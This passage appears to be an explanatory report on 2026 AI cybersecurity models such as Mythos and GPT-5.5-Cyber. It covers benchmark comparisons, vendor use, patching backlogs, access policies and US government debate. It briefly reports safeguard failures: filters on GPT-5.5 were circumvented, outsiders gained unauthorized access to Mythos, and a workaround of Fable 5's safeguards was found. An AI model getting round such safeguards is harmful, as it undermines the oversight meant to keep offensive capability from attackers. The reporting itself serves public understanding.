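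UK AISI had also built a range called "Doing Life", which is similar to The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every machine, old protocols switched off, and network traffic that can't be altered in transit. These are basic precautions, and there was still nobody responding to alarms, but no model it had tested completed the range. The best runs fell just short, reaching step 21 of 23. The models succeeded on The Last Ones partly because the simulated company was so badly protected.

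### Where Mythos had the clearer lead

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was much better at developing exploits. It was less sure about Mythos's advantage in finding vulnerabilities, because earlier models were already good at that and Anthropic's partners had a lot of free computing to use in the search.

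The gap is clearest on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine and counts how many of 16 stages it completes, from reaching the faulty code to taking control. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.90 stages and GPT-5.5 completed 4.44. Anthropic has an interest in that result, but it ran the models with the benchmark's standard software, and a few lucky attempts can't explain a difference of more than five stages.

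Mythos Preview had only a small lead on Irregular's long attack scenarios, succeeding 29.2 per cent of the time compared with 26 per cent for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that the two companies' figures were comparable.

XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing, compared the models at finding vulnerabilities. Its chart shows odds, the ratio of finds to misses, of nearly 11 for Mythos and roughly 7.5 for GPT-5.5. This means Mythos found about 92 per cent of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 about 88 per cent, so GPT-5.5 missed roughly 40 per cent more. According to The Decoder, XBOW also found that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

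The commentary *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* suggests that Mythos was also better at combining its skills at scale, which the tests didn't fully capture. This is plausible given Cooling Tower, but it rests on judgement rather than measurement.

The only numerical comparison between the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview and Mythos Preview is on CyberGym, where GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.9 per cent in OpenAI's test and Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent in Anthropic's. So "roughly on par" was defensible for reproducing known flaws, and probably for short security tasks, but doubtful for writing difficult exploits. That doubt matters because controlled testing of exploits was one of the main reasons to use the preview instead of GPT-5.5.

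### How fast these abilities were growing

UK AISI also used its short tasks to estimate how quickly models were improving. It assigned each task the time a human expert would need, then calculated the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend.

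Two companies made the jump within weeks of each other, which suggests that it didn't depend on a technique known only to Anthropic. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI attributed the gains to general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently. If so, other developers' models should reach the same level.

The doubling time is a rough figure, for several reasons:

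- The institute timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
- Only six tasks take eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12. Mythos solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once the institute lifted its limit on tokens. The suite was too easy to show where either model would start to fail.
- The trend rests on a small number of models, although leaving out any one of them only moves the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

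The token limit matters most. To keep old and new models comparable, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allowed on the ranges. In *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, AISI found that the trend for models of the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. That is longer than any task in the May suite, so the estimate must be partly extrapolation.

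These figures also measure performance on self-contained puzzles rather than attacks on real companies. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply that time horizons in software engineering double every 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that UK AISI's trend is peculiar to its own tasks.

### The full GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5

In June both companies had new models. OpenAI reported 85.6 per cent on CyberGym for the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Anthropic had reported 83.8 per cent for Mythos 5. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* compared the two scores.

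Each company tested its own model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 one attempt at each of the 1,507 tasks. OpenAI's announcement didn't include such details, and test conditions can change a score by more than the difference between these models' scores.

The lead of 1.8 points amounts to about 27 tasks. If the two scores are treated as independent samples, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 17 per cent of the time. A task-by-task comparison could be more decisive because both models attempted the same tasks, but it would require results for each task.

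CyberGym was also becoming less able to distinguish between models this strong. Mythos 5 crashed the target program in 99.4 per cent of tasks, so in most of its failures it caused a crash without reproducing the specified flaw. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 per cent of the tasks describe the flaw too vaguely for it to be identified, and suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated.

OpenAI's gains over GPT-5.5 were larger on ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro, which are harder benchmarks. The Decoder's table has no Mythos 5 score for either, so the claim that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic rested on an easier benchmark that was the least suited to testing it.

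## What security companies did with the models

OpenAI began with security vendors because they can pass on the benefits to customers who don't use the model themselves. A company that filters traffic for thousands of websites could use GPT-5.5 to write a better filtering rule and send it to all of them the same day. In its May announcement, OpenAI wrote that vendors "sit where model capability can become customer protection". By September, its partners had announced more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026).

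There is much less evidence about GPT-5.5-Cyber itself. Among the large vendors, only Palo Alto Networks seems to have published results from work that included it, and the company didn't separate GPT-5.5-Cyber's results from those of other models. The clearest account comes from Trail of Bits, a security consultancy that works with OpenAI to repair open-source software.

### One flaw through the chain

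OpenAI described a "security flywheel" in which each kind of vendor handles a different part of the response to a flaw. The React flaw that the shop's engineer patched can serve as an example:

| Step | What it would mean for the React flaw | Partners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and patching | A researcher finds the flaw, writes a proof of concept, and sends it to React's developers with advice on a fix | Intel |
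| Dependency checks | A tool warns programmers, or stops them from releasing their code, if it includes a vulnerable version of React | Snyk |
| Detection | Monitoring software raises an alarm if the shop's web server starts running strange commands | SentinelOne, CrowdStrike |
| Temporary network rules | A filter in front of the shop blocks requests that look like the attack | Cisco, Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks |

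OpenAI placed Intel, Snyk, SentinelOne and Cisco at these steps in its announcement. This report places the other three according to what they sell. Several companies work at more than one step.

Cloudflare could put a network rule in front of the shop within hours, while the engineer might need days to test and install the new version of React. The rule doesn't remove the flaw, and an attacker may find a way to disguise the request, but it gives the engineer time to patch. Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this virtual patching and predicts that companies will need it to cope with a "deluge of patches" for flaws that AI has found.

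A working proof of concept helps at several of these steps. React's developers can use it to confirm the flaw, SentinelOne to see what traces the attack leaves, and Cloudflare to check that its rule blocks the attack. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber for partners who needed such exploits and ran into refusals.

### Which companies used GPT-5.5-Cyber

Cisco, Intel, SentinelOne and Snyk supplied statements for the May announcement, but none mentioned GPT-5.5-Cyber. Cisco and SentinelOne praised GPT-5.5, Snyk said it was deploying GPT-5.5 and Trusted Access, and Intel said it looked forward to working with OpenAI. The statements on an early version of OpenAI's partner page were similar. Cloudflare, for example, said it was using GPT-5.5 to look for weaknesses in its own systems. The omission is unsurprising because OpenAI's partner programme didn't include GPT-5.5-Cyber when it began in June.

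Some companies named GPT-5.5-Cyber on their own websites:

- Cisco's *Shields up* says the company gained access to the model. It also says that Cisco uses advanced AI models to find and fix flaws, but it gives no results for this one.
- Zscaler's *The Next Advancement with OpenAI* lists three uses: testing customers' AI systems for weaknesses, checking Zscaler's own software, and speeding up investigations. It gives no figures.
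- Peterson, in *GPT-5.5-Cyber is here. What it means for defenders operating at the frontier*, wrote that Sophos was using "these models", but described GPT-5.5-Cyber as being for a smaller group of approved partners. It isn't clear whether Sophos belonged to that group.

CrowdStrike joined Trusted Access in April, when GPT-5.4-Cyber was the newest security model, according to CrowdStrike's *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026). In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced the use of GPT-5.6-Cyber to assess customers' exposure to AI-assisted attacks. Cloudflare published an account of hunting for vulnerabilities with Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview. These companies may also have used GPT-5.5-Cyber without saying so.

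### Palo Alto Networks' 75 flaws

Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with AI models, including Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. On 13 May it published 26 CVEs (numbered public records of known vulnerabilities) covering 75 separate issues. It usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month. The company said nobody was exploiting any of the flaws.

GPT-5.5-Cyber probably accounts for only a small part of Palo Alto Networks' scan results. The company had been testing Mythos since 7 April, whereas OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview six days before the results came out. Unless the company had early access, it could have used GPT-5.5-Cyber only at the end of the scan.

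The comparison with a normal month also exaggerates the models' lasting effect, because this was the first full scan and would have picked up flaws that had built up over years. A second scan with the same tools should find fewer.

Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of the scan's findings were false alarms on average, though the rate varied widely. At that rate, 75 real flaws would come with about 32 false alarms. The company's staff also spent a long time building software to give the models context about each product and limit what the models could do. Lee Klarich, the chief product officer, told Axios that the Anthropic and OpenAI models were similarly powerful but tended to find different kinds of flaws, so companies should use several.

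The security blog flyingpenguin disputes the company's account, arguing that its own list of security advisories contradicts the guide in at least three ways.

### OpenAI's own claims

In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber had helped to scale up automated red teaming of critical systems and to confirm high-severity vulnerabilities during alpha testing, before the preview. OpenAI didn't name the systems, say how many vulnerabilities the model had helped to confirm or say who did the testing. It promised a technical account but doesn't seem to have published one. In August, OpenAI described a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in some detail, but it had found that flaw with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

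The nearest substitute is a list of findings in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), published on 22 June. Only one entry names GPT-5.5-Cyber:

| Software | Reported findings | Model or tool named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | Hundreds of issues, with 24 exploits for gaining higher privileges and 8 proofs of concept for leaking memory addresses | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Firefox | One flaw in the part that runs WebAssembly code | GPT-5.5 |
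| FreeBSD | Several privilege flaws, found by the security company Calif | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| FreeBSD, wider search | 34 vulnerabilities, with 7 proofs of concept for gaining higher privileges | None |
| OpenBSD | A 23-year-old memory flaw | "Our models" |
| Chrome's JavaScript engine | 5 exploitable vulnerabilities | None |
| Safari | More than 10 exploitable vulnerabilities in about a week | None |

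The Linux exploits are serious because they let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take wider control of it, which is often an attacker's next step after getting in. But OpenAI didn't say whether each of the 24 exploits used a different flaw, or how many of the flaws the kernel's developers had fixed.

Mozilla patched the Firefox flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into software. According to OpenAI, the patch led five of the six teams targeting Firefox to withdraw. If so, those teams had probably been relying on the same flaw, and attackers could have found it too.

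### A fuzzing lab for zlib

Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to look for flaws in zlib, a widely used data compression library, and described the work in *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026). Its engineers told the model to find a class of bugs that is especially dangerous in compression software, but not how to find them. They ran it through a Codex command that keeps the agent working towards one objective over many steps.

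So many people have read zlib's source code that reading it again was unlikely to turn up much. The model chose fuzzing instead, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs and watching for errors. It built the campaign over several hours:

1. It compiled zlib with extra checks that report memory errors, which might otherwise go unnoticed.
2. It took unusual cases from zlib's existing tests as starting inputs.
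3. It wrote small programs, called harnesses, to feed inputs to about a dozen parts of the library.
4. It compiled versions of zlib with different options, to reach code that the standard version leaves out.

Researchers were already fuzzing zlib by sending random inputs to its file-handling functions. The model's most successful harness instead imitated an operating system that can't accept data as fast as zlib supplies it. This put the library into valid but rare states, where the model found bugs.

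Early on, the model found a real crash that could happen only if another program called zlib in an extremely unlikely way. It recorded the crash as unreachable, moved on, and later found more serious problems. Trail of Bits gives part of the credit to strict rules about what counted as a reportable finding. Without such rules, the company would expect an agent to produce "mountains of noise".

OpenAI describes "dozens" of entry points and estimates that the work would take people at least several weeks. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports a dozen entry points and estimates two to three weeks for one expert. The firm's own figures are the better guide, and taking a day instead of two weeks is still a large saving.

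GPT-5.5-Cyber's share of the saving is less clear. Trail of Bits credits the model and the Codex command together, and it reports no comparison run with ordinary GPT-5.5. The work also took place before OpenAI released the more capable full version on 22 June, and neither company says whether the engineers used an early copy of it or the May preview.

### Why patching became the bottleneck

In June, OpenAI wrote that the bottleneck in security had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them. Suppose a project's volunteers can handle ten reports a week and receive eight. If people with AI models start sending 40, the backlog grows by 30 a week, and finding flaws even faster doesn't get more of them fixed. False reports also take up the volunteers' time, because someone has to investigate a report to learn that it is false.

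Many important projects have few people to do this work. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects. In 94 per cent of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90 per cent of the code added in a year.

OpenAI's main product for this problem is Codex Security, which works out how someone might attack a program, looks for flaws, tests them in isolation and proposes patches for a person to review. Between March and 22 June, it scanned more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and an automatic check classified more than 500,000 as fixed.

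The first number is the stronger evidence, because a person confirmed each fix. OpenAI didn't explain how the automatic check worked, and a finding can also disappear because a programmer deleted or rewrote the code for another reason. OpenAI also didn't break the totals down by severity or give the total number of findings, so the share that people fixed is unknown. In May, Quartz reported an earlier count of just over 3,000 fixed flaws rated critical or high. All of these totals are weak evidence about GPT-5.5-Cyber, since Codex Security was running two months before the preview existed.

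Patch the Planet, part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, adds human help. OpenAI pays security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and write patches together with the people who maintain open-source projects. In the first week, Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, including Python and the download tool cURL:

| First-week output | Submitted | Completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed code changes | 64 | 37 merged |
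| Public issue reports | 51 | 19 closed with a fix |

These figures leave out flaws that Trail of Bits reported privately. They include work that didn't fix a vulnerability, such as new tests and features, which the firm thinks may have been its best contributions.

Trail of Bits agrees with OpenAI that finding bugs is now the easy part. It found that models without guidance rate everything as critical. The best remedy was the project's own documentation of which attacks it tries to prevent and how it judges severity. Fixing can still be quick when the reports are good and the maintainers have time. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged fixes for eight privately reported problems within hours.

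The project's later totals, in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, show the size of the backlog. They cover 72 codebases and include work with newer models:

| Status | Issues | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported, no patch written yet | 1,376 | 67% |
| Patch written, not yet merged | 207 | 10% |
| Patch merged | 472 | 23% |
| Total | 2,055 | 100% |

Maintainers had accepted about 70 per cent of the existing patches, so the main delay was in writing them. The models can write patches too, but somebody who knows the code has to check that each patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else.

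A company with paid engineers can fix flaws faster. Palo Alto Networks had patches ready for all its customer-operated products when it announced its 75 flaws, about five weeks after it began testing Mythos. Its customers still had to install them. Cisco argues that publishing a separate CVE for every minor flaw slows customers down and shows attackers what they can exploit. It wants to highlight severe flaws and put minor fixes into regular updates. Customers would have fewer notices to read, but less information for deciding how urgently to install an update.

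## The dispute over how widely to share such models

In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their riskiest security tools from the public. Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI withheld only the version of GPT-5.5 that refused the fewest requests.

| Who wanted access in May 2026 | What Anthropic offered | What OpenAI offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any paying customer | Claude models that were weaker at hacking than Mythos | GPT-5.5 with standard filters |
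| Defenders who could prove their identity and purpose | No general route to Mythos | GPT-5.5 with fewer blocks |
| A small chosen group | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber preview |

Axios reported that about 40 organisations had access to Mythos. Anthropic's own figures add up to slightly more than 50, since it named 11 outside launch partners in Project Glasswing and gave access to over 40 other organisations. OpenAI has not said how many organisations had access to the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview, but it may have been fewer than had access to Mythos.

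Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and also worked with OpenAI. How widely the models were shared mattered more to defenders whom Anthropic hadn't invited, such as the engineer at the online shop. They could at least buy GPT-5.5 and apply to have fewer requests blocked.

### Project Glasswing and the case for a head start

The launch partners included the big technology companies, the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. The other organisations build or maintain critical software. All could use Mythos to scan their own code and open-source code.

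Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic's main argument is that defenders should get the model before everyone else. If Mythos can find a flaw in a browser that a billion people use, the browser's maker could use early access to fix the flaw and send every user the update. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the maker and criminals start searching at the same time, and a criminal needs to find only one flaw that the maker hasn't fixed yet.

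Anthropic had evidence that old software contains many flaws that earlier tools missed, which would make the head start more valuable. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

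On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access, a condition that is easier to insist on with 200 partners than with thousands.

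Simon Willison, who had no access to Mythos, found this reasonable. He considered the risks credible and thought it worth giving trusted teams extra time to deal with them.

Anthropic didn't present the restriction as permanent. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By that estimate, Glasswing had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

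### OpenAI's case for wide access

OpenAI made its case at the end of April in an action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Without naming Anthropic, it rejected limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners". It argued that criminals would use whatever tools they could get, that even mid-tier models already helped them, and that the strongest abilities would soon spread beyond a few American companies. OpenAI concluded that defenders had to move faster than attackers, and it counted hospitals, water utilities and local governments as defenders, as well as large software makers.

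The point about mid-tier models is a good reason to give defenders AI tools, but a weaker reason to sell the best model widely, because a criminal who already has a mediocre model can do more harm with a better one. OpenAI's case therefore depends on its filters and vetting keeping the extra ability from most attackers.

OpenAI also objected to a company deciding who gets access, writing in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed basing access on evidence of trust instead.

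OpenAI came closest to that principle with the middle access level but departed from it for GPT-5.5-Cyber by choosing a small set of partners itself. It was open about the exception, since the same April post said that models trained to be more permissive needed more restrictive deployment. But a penetration tester whom OpenAI turned down for the preview was still subject to a central decision about who gets which tools, much like a company that Anthropic left out of Glasswing.

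Small defenders may also be able to benefit from such models without direct access. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the capacity to run the models themselves, and proposes to reach them through security vendors and other intermediaries. Anthropic could help them in the same way without giving them accounts. For individuals, OpenAI cites the more than 15 million messages a month in which people ask ChatGPT whether something is a scam, but answering those doesn't require a security model.

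The defenders who gained most from OpenAI's policy were probably those who had the skill to use a strong model themselves but weren't important enough for Anthropic's list.

### What the companies said about each other

According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that Anthropic's message amounted to announcing a bomb and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He suggested that some people in technology used safety as a reason to keep AI in fewer hands, and said OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

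The $100 million figure is odd, because Anthropic was giving its partners credits worth that amount. The broader suspicion is harder to dismiss, since the warnings about Mythos did advertise it and Anthropic planned to charge for it later. But the warnings could still be true, and UK AISI's tests soon confirmed that Mythos was unusually capable.

About a week later, Altman announced that GPT-5.5-Cyber would go to "critical cyber defenders". AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report, treated this as OpenAI doing what it had criticised. That is partly right, because OpenAI had restricted its most permissive model, as it had with GPT-5.4-Cyber before Altman gave the interview. Unlike Anthropic, though, it was also selling the underlying model to the public.

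Anthropic's comments were less direct. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had highly robust safeguards against the misuse of Mythos-level hacking skills. By then, GPT-5.5 had been on sale for nearly six weeks. OpenAI had said in April that its existing safeguards were good enough for the broad release of its current models, and that it expected versions of them to be enough for stronger ones.

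A week after saying this, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public, probably because it had settled for safeguards that were strong but less precise than it had wanted. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 passed risky security questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic accepted that some legitimate work would be redirected too.

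The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because it was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied on 12 June, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that GPT-5.5 and other models offered the same level of capability and that defenders used that capability every day. The demonstration of the workaround had turned up only minor flaws that were already known, so Anthropic wasn't admitting that restricting Mythos had been pointless.

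### Who got left out

Some critics objected to how much power either policy gave to AI companies. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argued that Glasswing concentrated power and risk in a barely regulated company, and that thieves now had more reason to steal the model. It quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits" for almost every well-known software project.

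Anthropic's partial answer was to publish cryptographic hashes of its descriptions of flaws that nobody had fixed yet. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that doesn't reveal the text. When Anthropic later releases a description, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that Anthropic had it when the hash was published. This makes it harder to alter the record of a flaw afterwards, but it doesn't stop the company from misusing the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such projects.

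Piper's concern applies to OpenAI too. Any developer can search for flaws with a new model before releasing it, whatever its release policy.

Axios reported that security companies had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos, because vendors without it could fall behind rivals that had it. Selective access also benefited the AI companies, which could sell dangerous abilities while keeping them from the public.

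The Linux Foundation was a Glasswing partner, and open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but many would only receive reports from companies that had scanned their code. Anthropic had committed 25 times as much in model usage credits as in donations to open-source security, which looks lopsided if the shortage is of people to check and fix the findings.

Small companies could be at a disadvantage under any policy. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*) that he expected AI-assisted attacks to hit them disproportionately and thought defenders who didn't use AI had no chance of keeping up.

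Foreign defenders had reason to worry about relying on either company's best model, because their access depended on the US government's permission. All 11 outside launch partners in Anthropic's Glasswing were American. Ten days after Anthropic extended the project abroad, the US order led the company to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Meanwhile, OpenAI was signing access agreements with allied governments. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) could not establish why OpenAI was free to proceed when Anthropic wasn't.

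### How long the head start lasted

Much of the dispute depends on how soon rivals match a model, how fast people install patches, and how well vetting and filters work. Anthropic's policy makes the most sense if rivals are slow to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) noted that UK AISI had found the two models comparable and that anyone could get GPT-5.5. He also cited an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well, although it needed more guidance and supporting software (scaffolding) from its user.

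If Schneier is right, Anthropic was withholding something that attackers could already buy. This objection is good for finding flaws but weaker for writing exploits, where Mythos had a clearer lead. To use much of the capability Schneier described, an attacker also had to get past the filters that had blocked GPT-5.5 in ExploitGym. An attacker might avoid the filters by using the smaller model, but would need the skill to build the scaffolding.

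A break-in that summer shows how quickly publicly available models were improving. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers at Hacktron, a security company, used Claude Opus 4.8 in late July to find flaws in the software behind OpenAI's community forum, but the model couldn't exploit them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that same night, and by the next day the researchers could get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users, including OpenAI employees. The work took less than three days, and one researcher estimated that it would have taken two to three months without Claude.

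The researchers were working within OpenAI's bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, partly to earn access to one of OpenAI's less restricted security models. The case shows that, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, experts could carry out a serious attack with models on general sale. Because the researchers were already skilled, it doesn't show what a novice could do.

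### How long patches take

A head start protects people only if the patch reaches them before attackers find the flaw. Suppose a software maker needs two weeks to find a flaw and six to fix it, and most customers take another eight weeks to install the update. The maker would need a head start of 16 weeks. Six months would be long enough, but 16 days would run out before the patch was ready.

By early June, Glasswing's partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP warned that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI to outpace their patching.

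Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because they can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. A customer who installs the patch late may be in more danger than before it was published. AI models are getting better at turning known flaws into exploits, so customers probably have less and less time to install a patch.

Slow patching gives some support to each side. Software makers need a longer head start, as Anthropic argued, but many people also need help fixing vulnerabilities, and they may not need the most dangerous model for that. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a product built on the publicly available Opus 4.8, had helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. AI companies can therefore share good patching tools widely while restricting access to the model that is best at writing exploits.

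### Leaks, filters and known misuse

The best-documented failure happened under the narrower policy. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group on a private Discord channel had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier leak. The Next Web adds that the group collected intelligence on unreleased AI models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

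Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

Lindner thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. For example, if 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in an outsider, the chance of at least one leak is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2000). But the actual leak reportedly came through a contractor, so even a much shorter list of partners might not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but this is a guess based on how easily the Discord group got in.

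OpenAI's policy creates more accounts to steal, though most of them give access to a less permissive model. The Hacktron case suggests one way to steal an account without tricking its owner. Trusted Access applicants had posted about their verification problems on the forum involved in that case, so an attacker might have reached a verified account.

The two programmes' records on misuse are hard to compare. The public knows about the Mythos leak because the people involved showed it to a journalist, whereas a criminal or a spy would have kept it secret. OpenAI does not publish a count of removals for misuse.

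Filters failed too when UK AISI got around the ones on GPT-5.5. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a general method of attack, but it expects somebody eventually will, and it suspects no company can make a model fully resistant. It therefore relies partly on monitoring, and keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. By June, Anthropic was defending a public release on much the same grounds as OpenAI, arguing that imperfect filters combined with monitoring reduce the risk enough.

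### How the policies converged

In August, Anthropic began offering more customers the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer might receive a suggested patch from a security product but be unable to ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI's partner programme had worked similarly since June. This approach suits a small hospital better than it suits the shop's engineer, who needs the exploit itself.

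Anthropic's three access levels, introduced in October, resemble OpenAI's. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic opens the lowest level to individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers, and aims to decide on their applications within two days. The middle level covers penetration testing and exploit development, with up to 75 users per organisation. The top level is for testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users, and the US government takes part in reviewing applications.

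Anthropic now accepts many of the people its April policy excluded, though both companies still reserve their most permissive access for a few. A penetration tester who works alone can join Anthropic's lowest level but can't apply for the level that covers penetration testing, which is open only to organisations.

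## How the White House debated control over such releases

When OpenAI opened the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview on 7 May 2026, the US government had no formal role in deciding who received it. CAISI tested unreleased models, but only for companies that agreed to take part. Since at least late April, White House officials had been discussing whether to go further. That would have been a change in policy, because President Donald Trump had revoked a Biden administration order requiring AI developers to share their safety test results with the government on the first day of his current term, in January 2025.

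On 2 June, Trump signed an order that invites but doesn't require companies to give the government early access to their most capable models. In the weeks before, reporters described several stricter plans, mostly citing unnamed sources, and White House officials called talk of such orders "speculation".

### Briefings and meetings in April

OpenAI showed its security models to officials before the debate became public. On 21 April, it presented GPT-5.4-Cyber, the preview's predecessor, to federal staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), the company was also arranging access for state governments. That week it began briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 28 April, OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according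 to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

CAISI had tested GPT-5.5 before its release, but there is less evidence that the government tested GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Washington think tank CSIS writes in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost* that OpenAI previewed the model to a select group of companies and "relevant agencies". CSIS doesn't name the agencies or say when they got access. They may have tested the model before 7 May, or only used it for defence afterwards, like other approved customers.

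In the last week of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, held two meetings about Mythos and similar models, one with technology and security companies and the other with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites two unnamed sources for the meetings. The same sources said the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. One of them said work on the plan had begun before Mythos appeared. The plan was about governments' own use of AI, so it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from selling GPT-5.5 to anyone else.

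### "Just like an FDA drug"

On 4 May, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order to create a working group of officials and technology executives, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The group would design a way to oversee new models, possibly including a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) adds that the White House had described some of its plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before.

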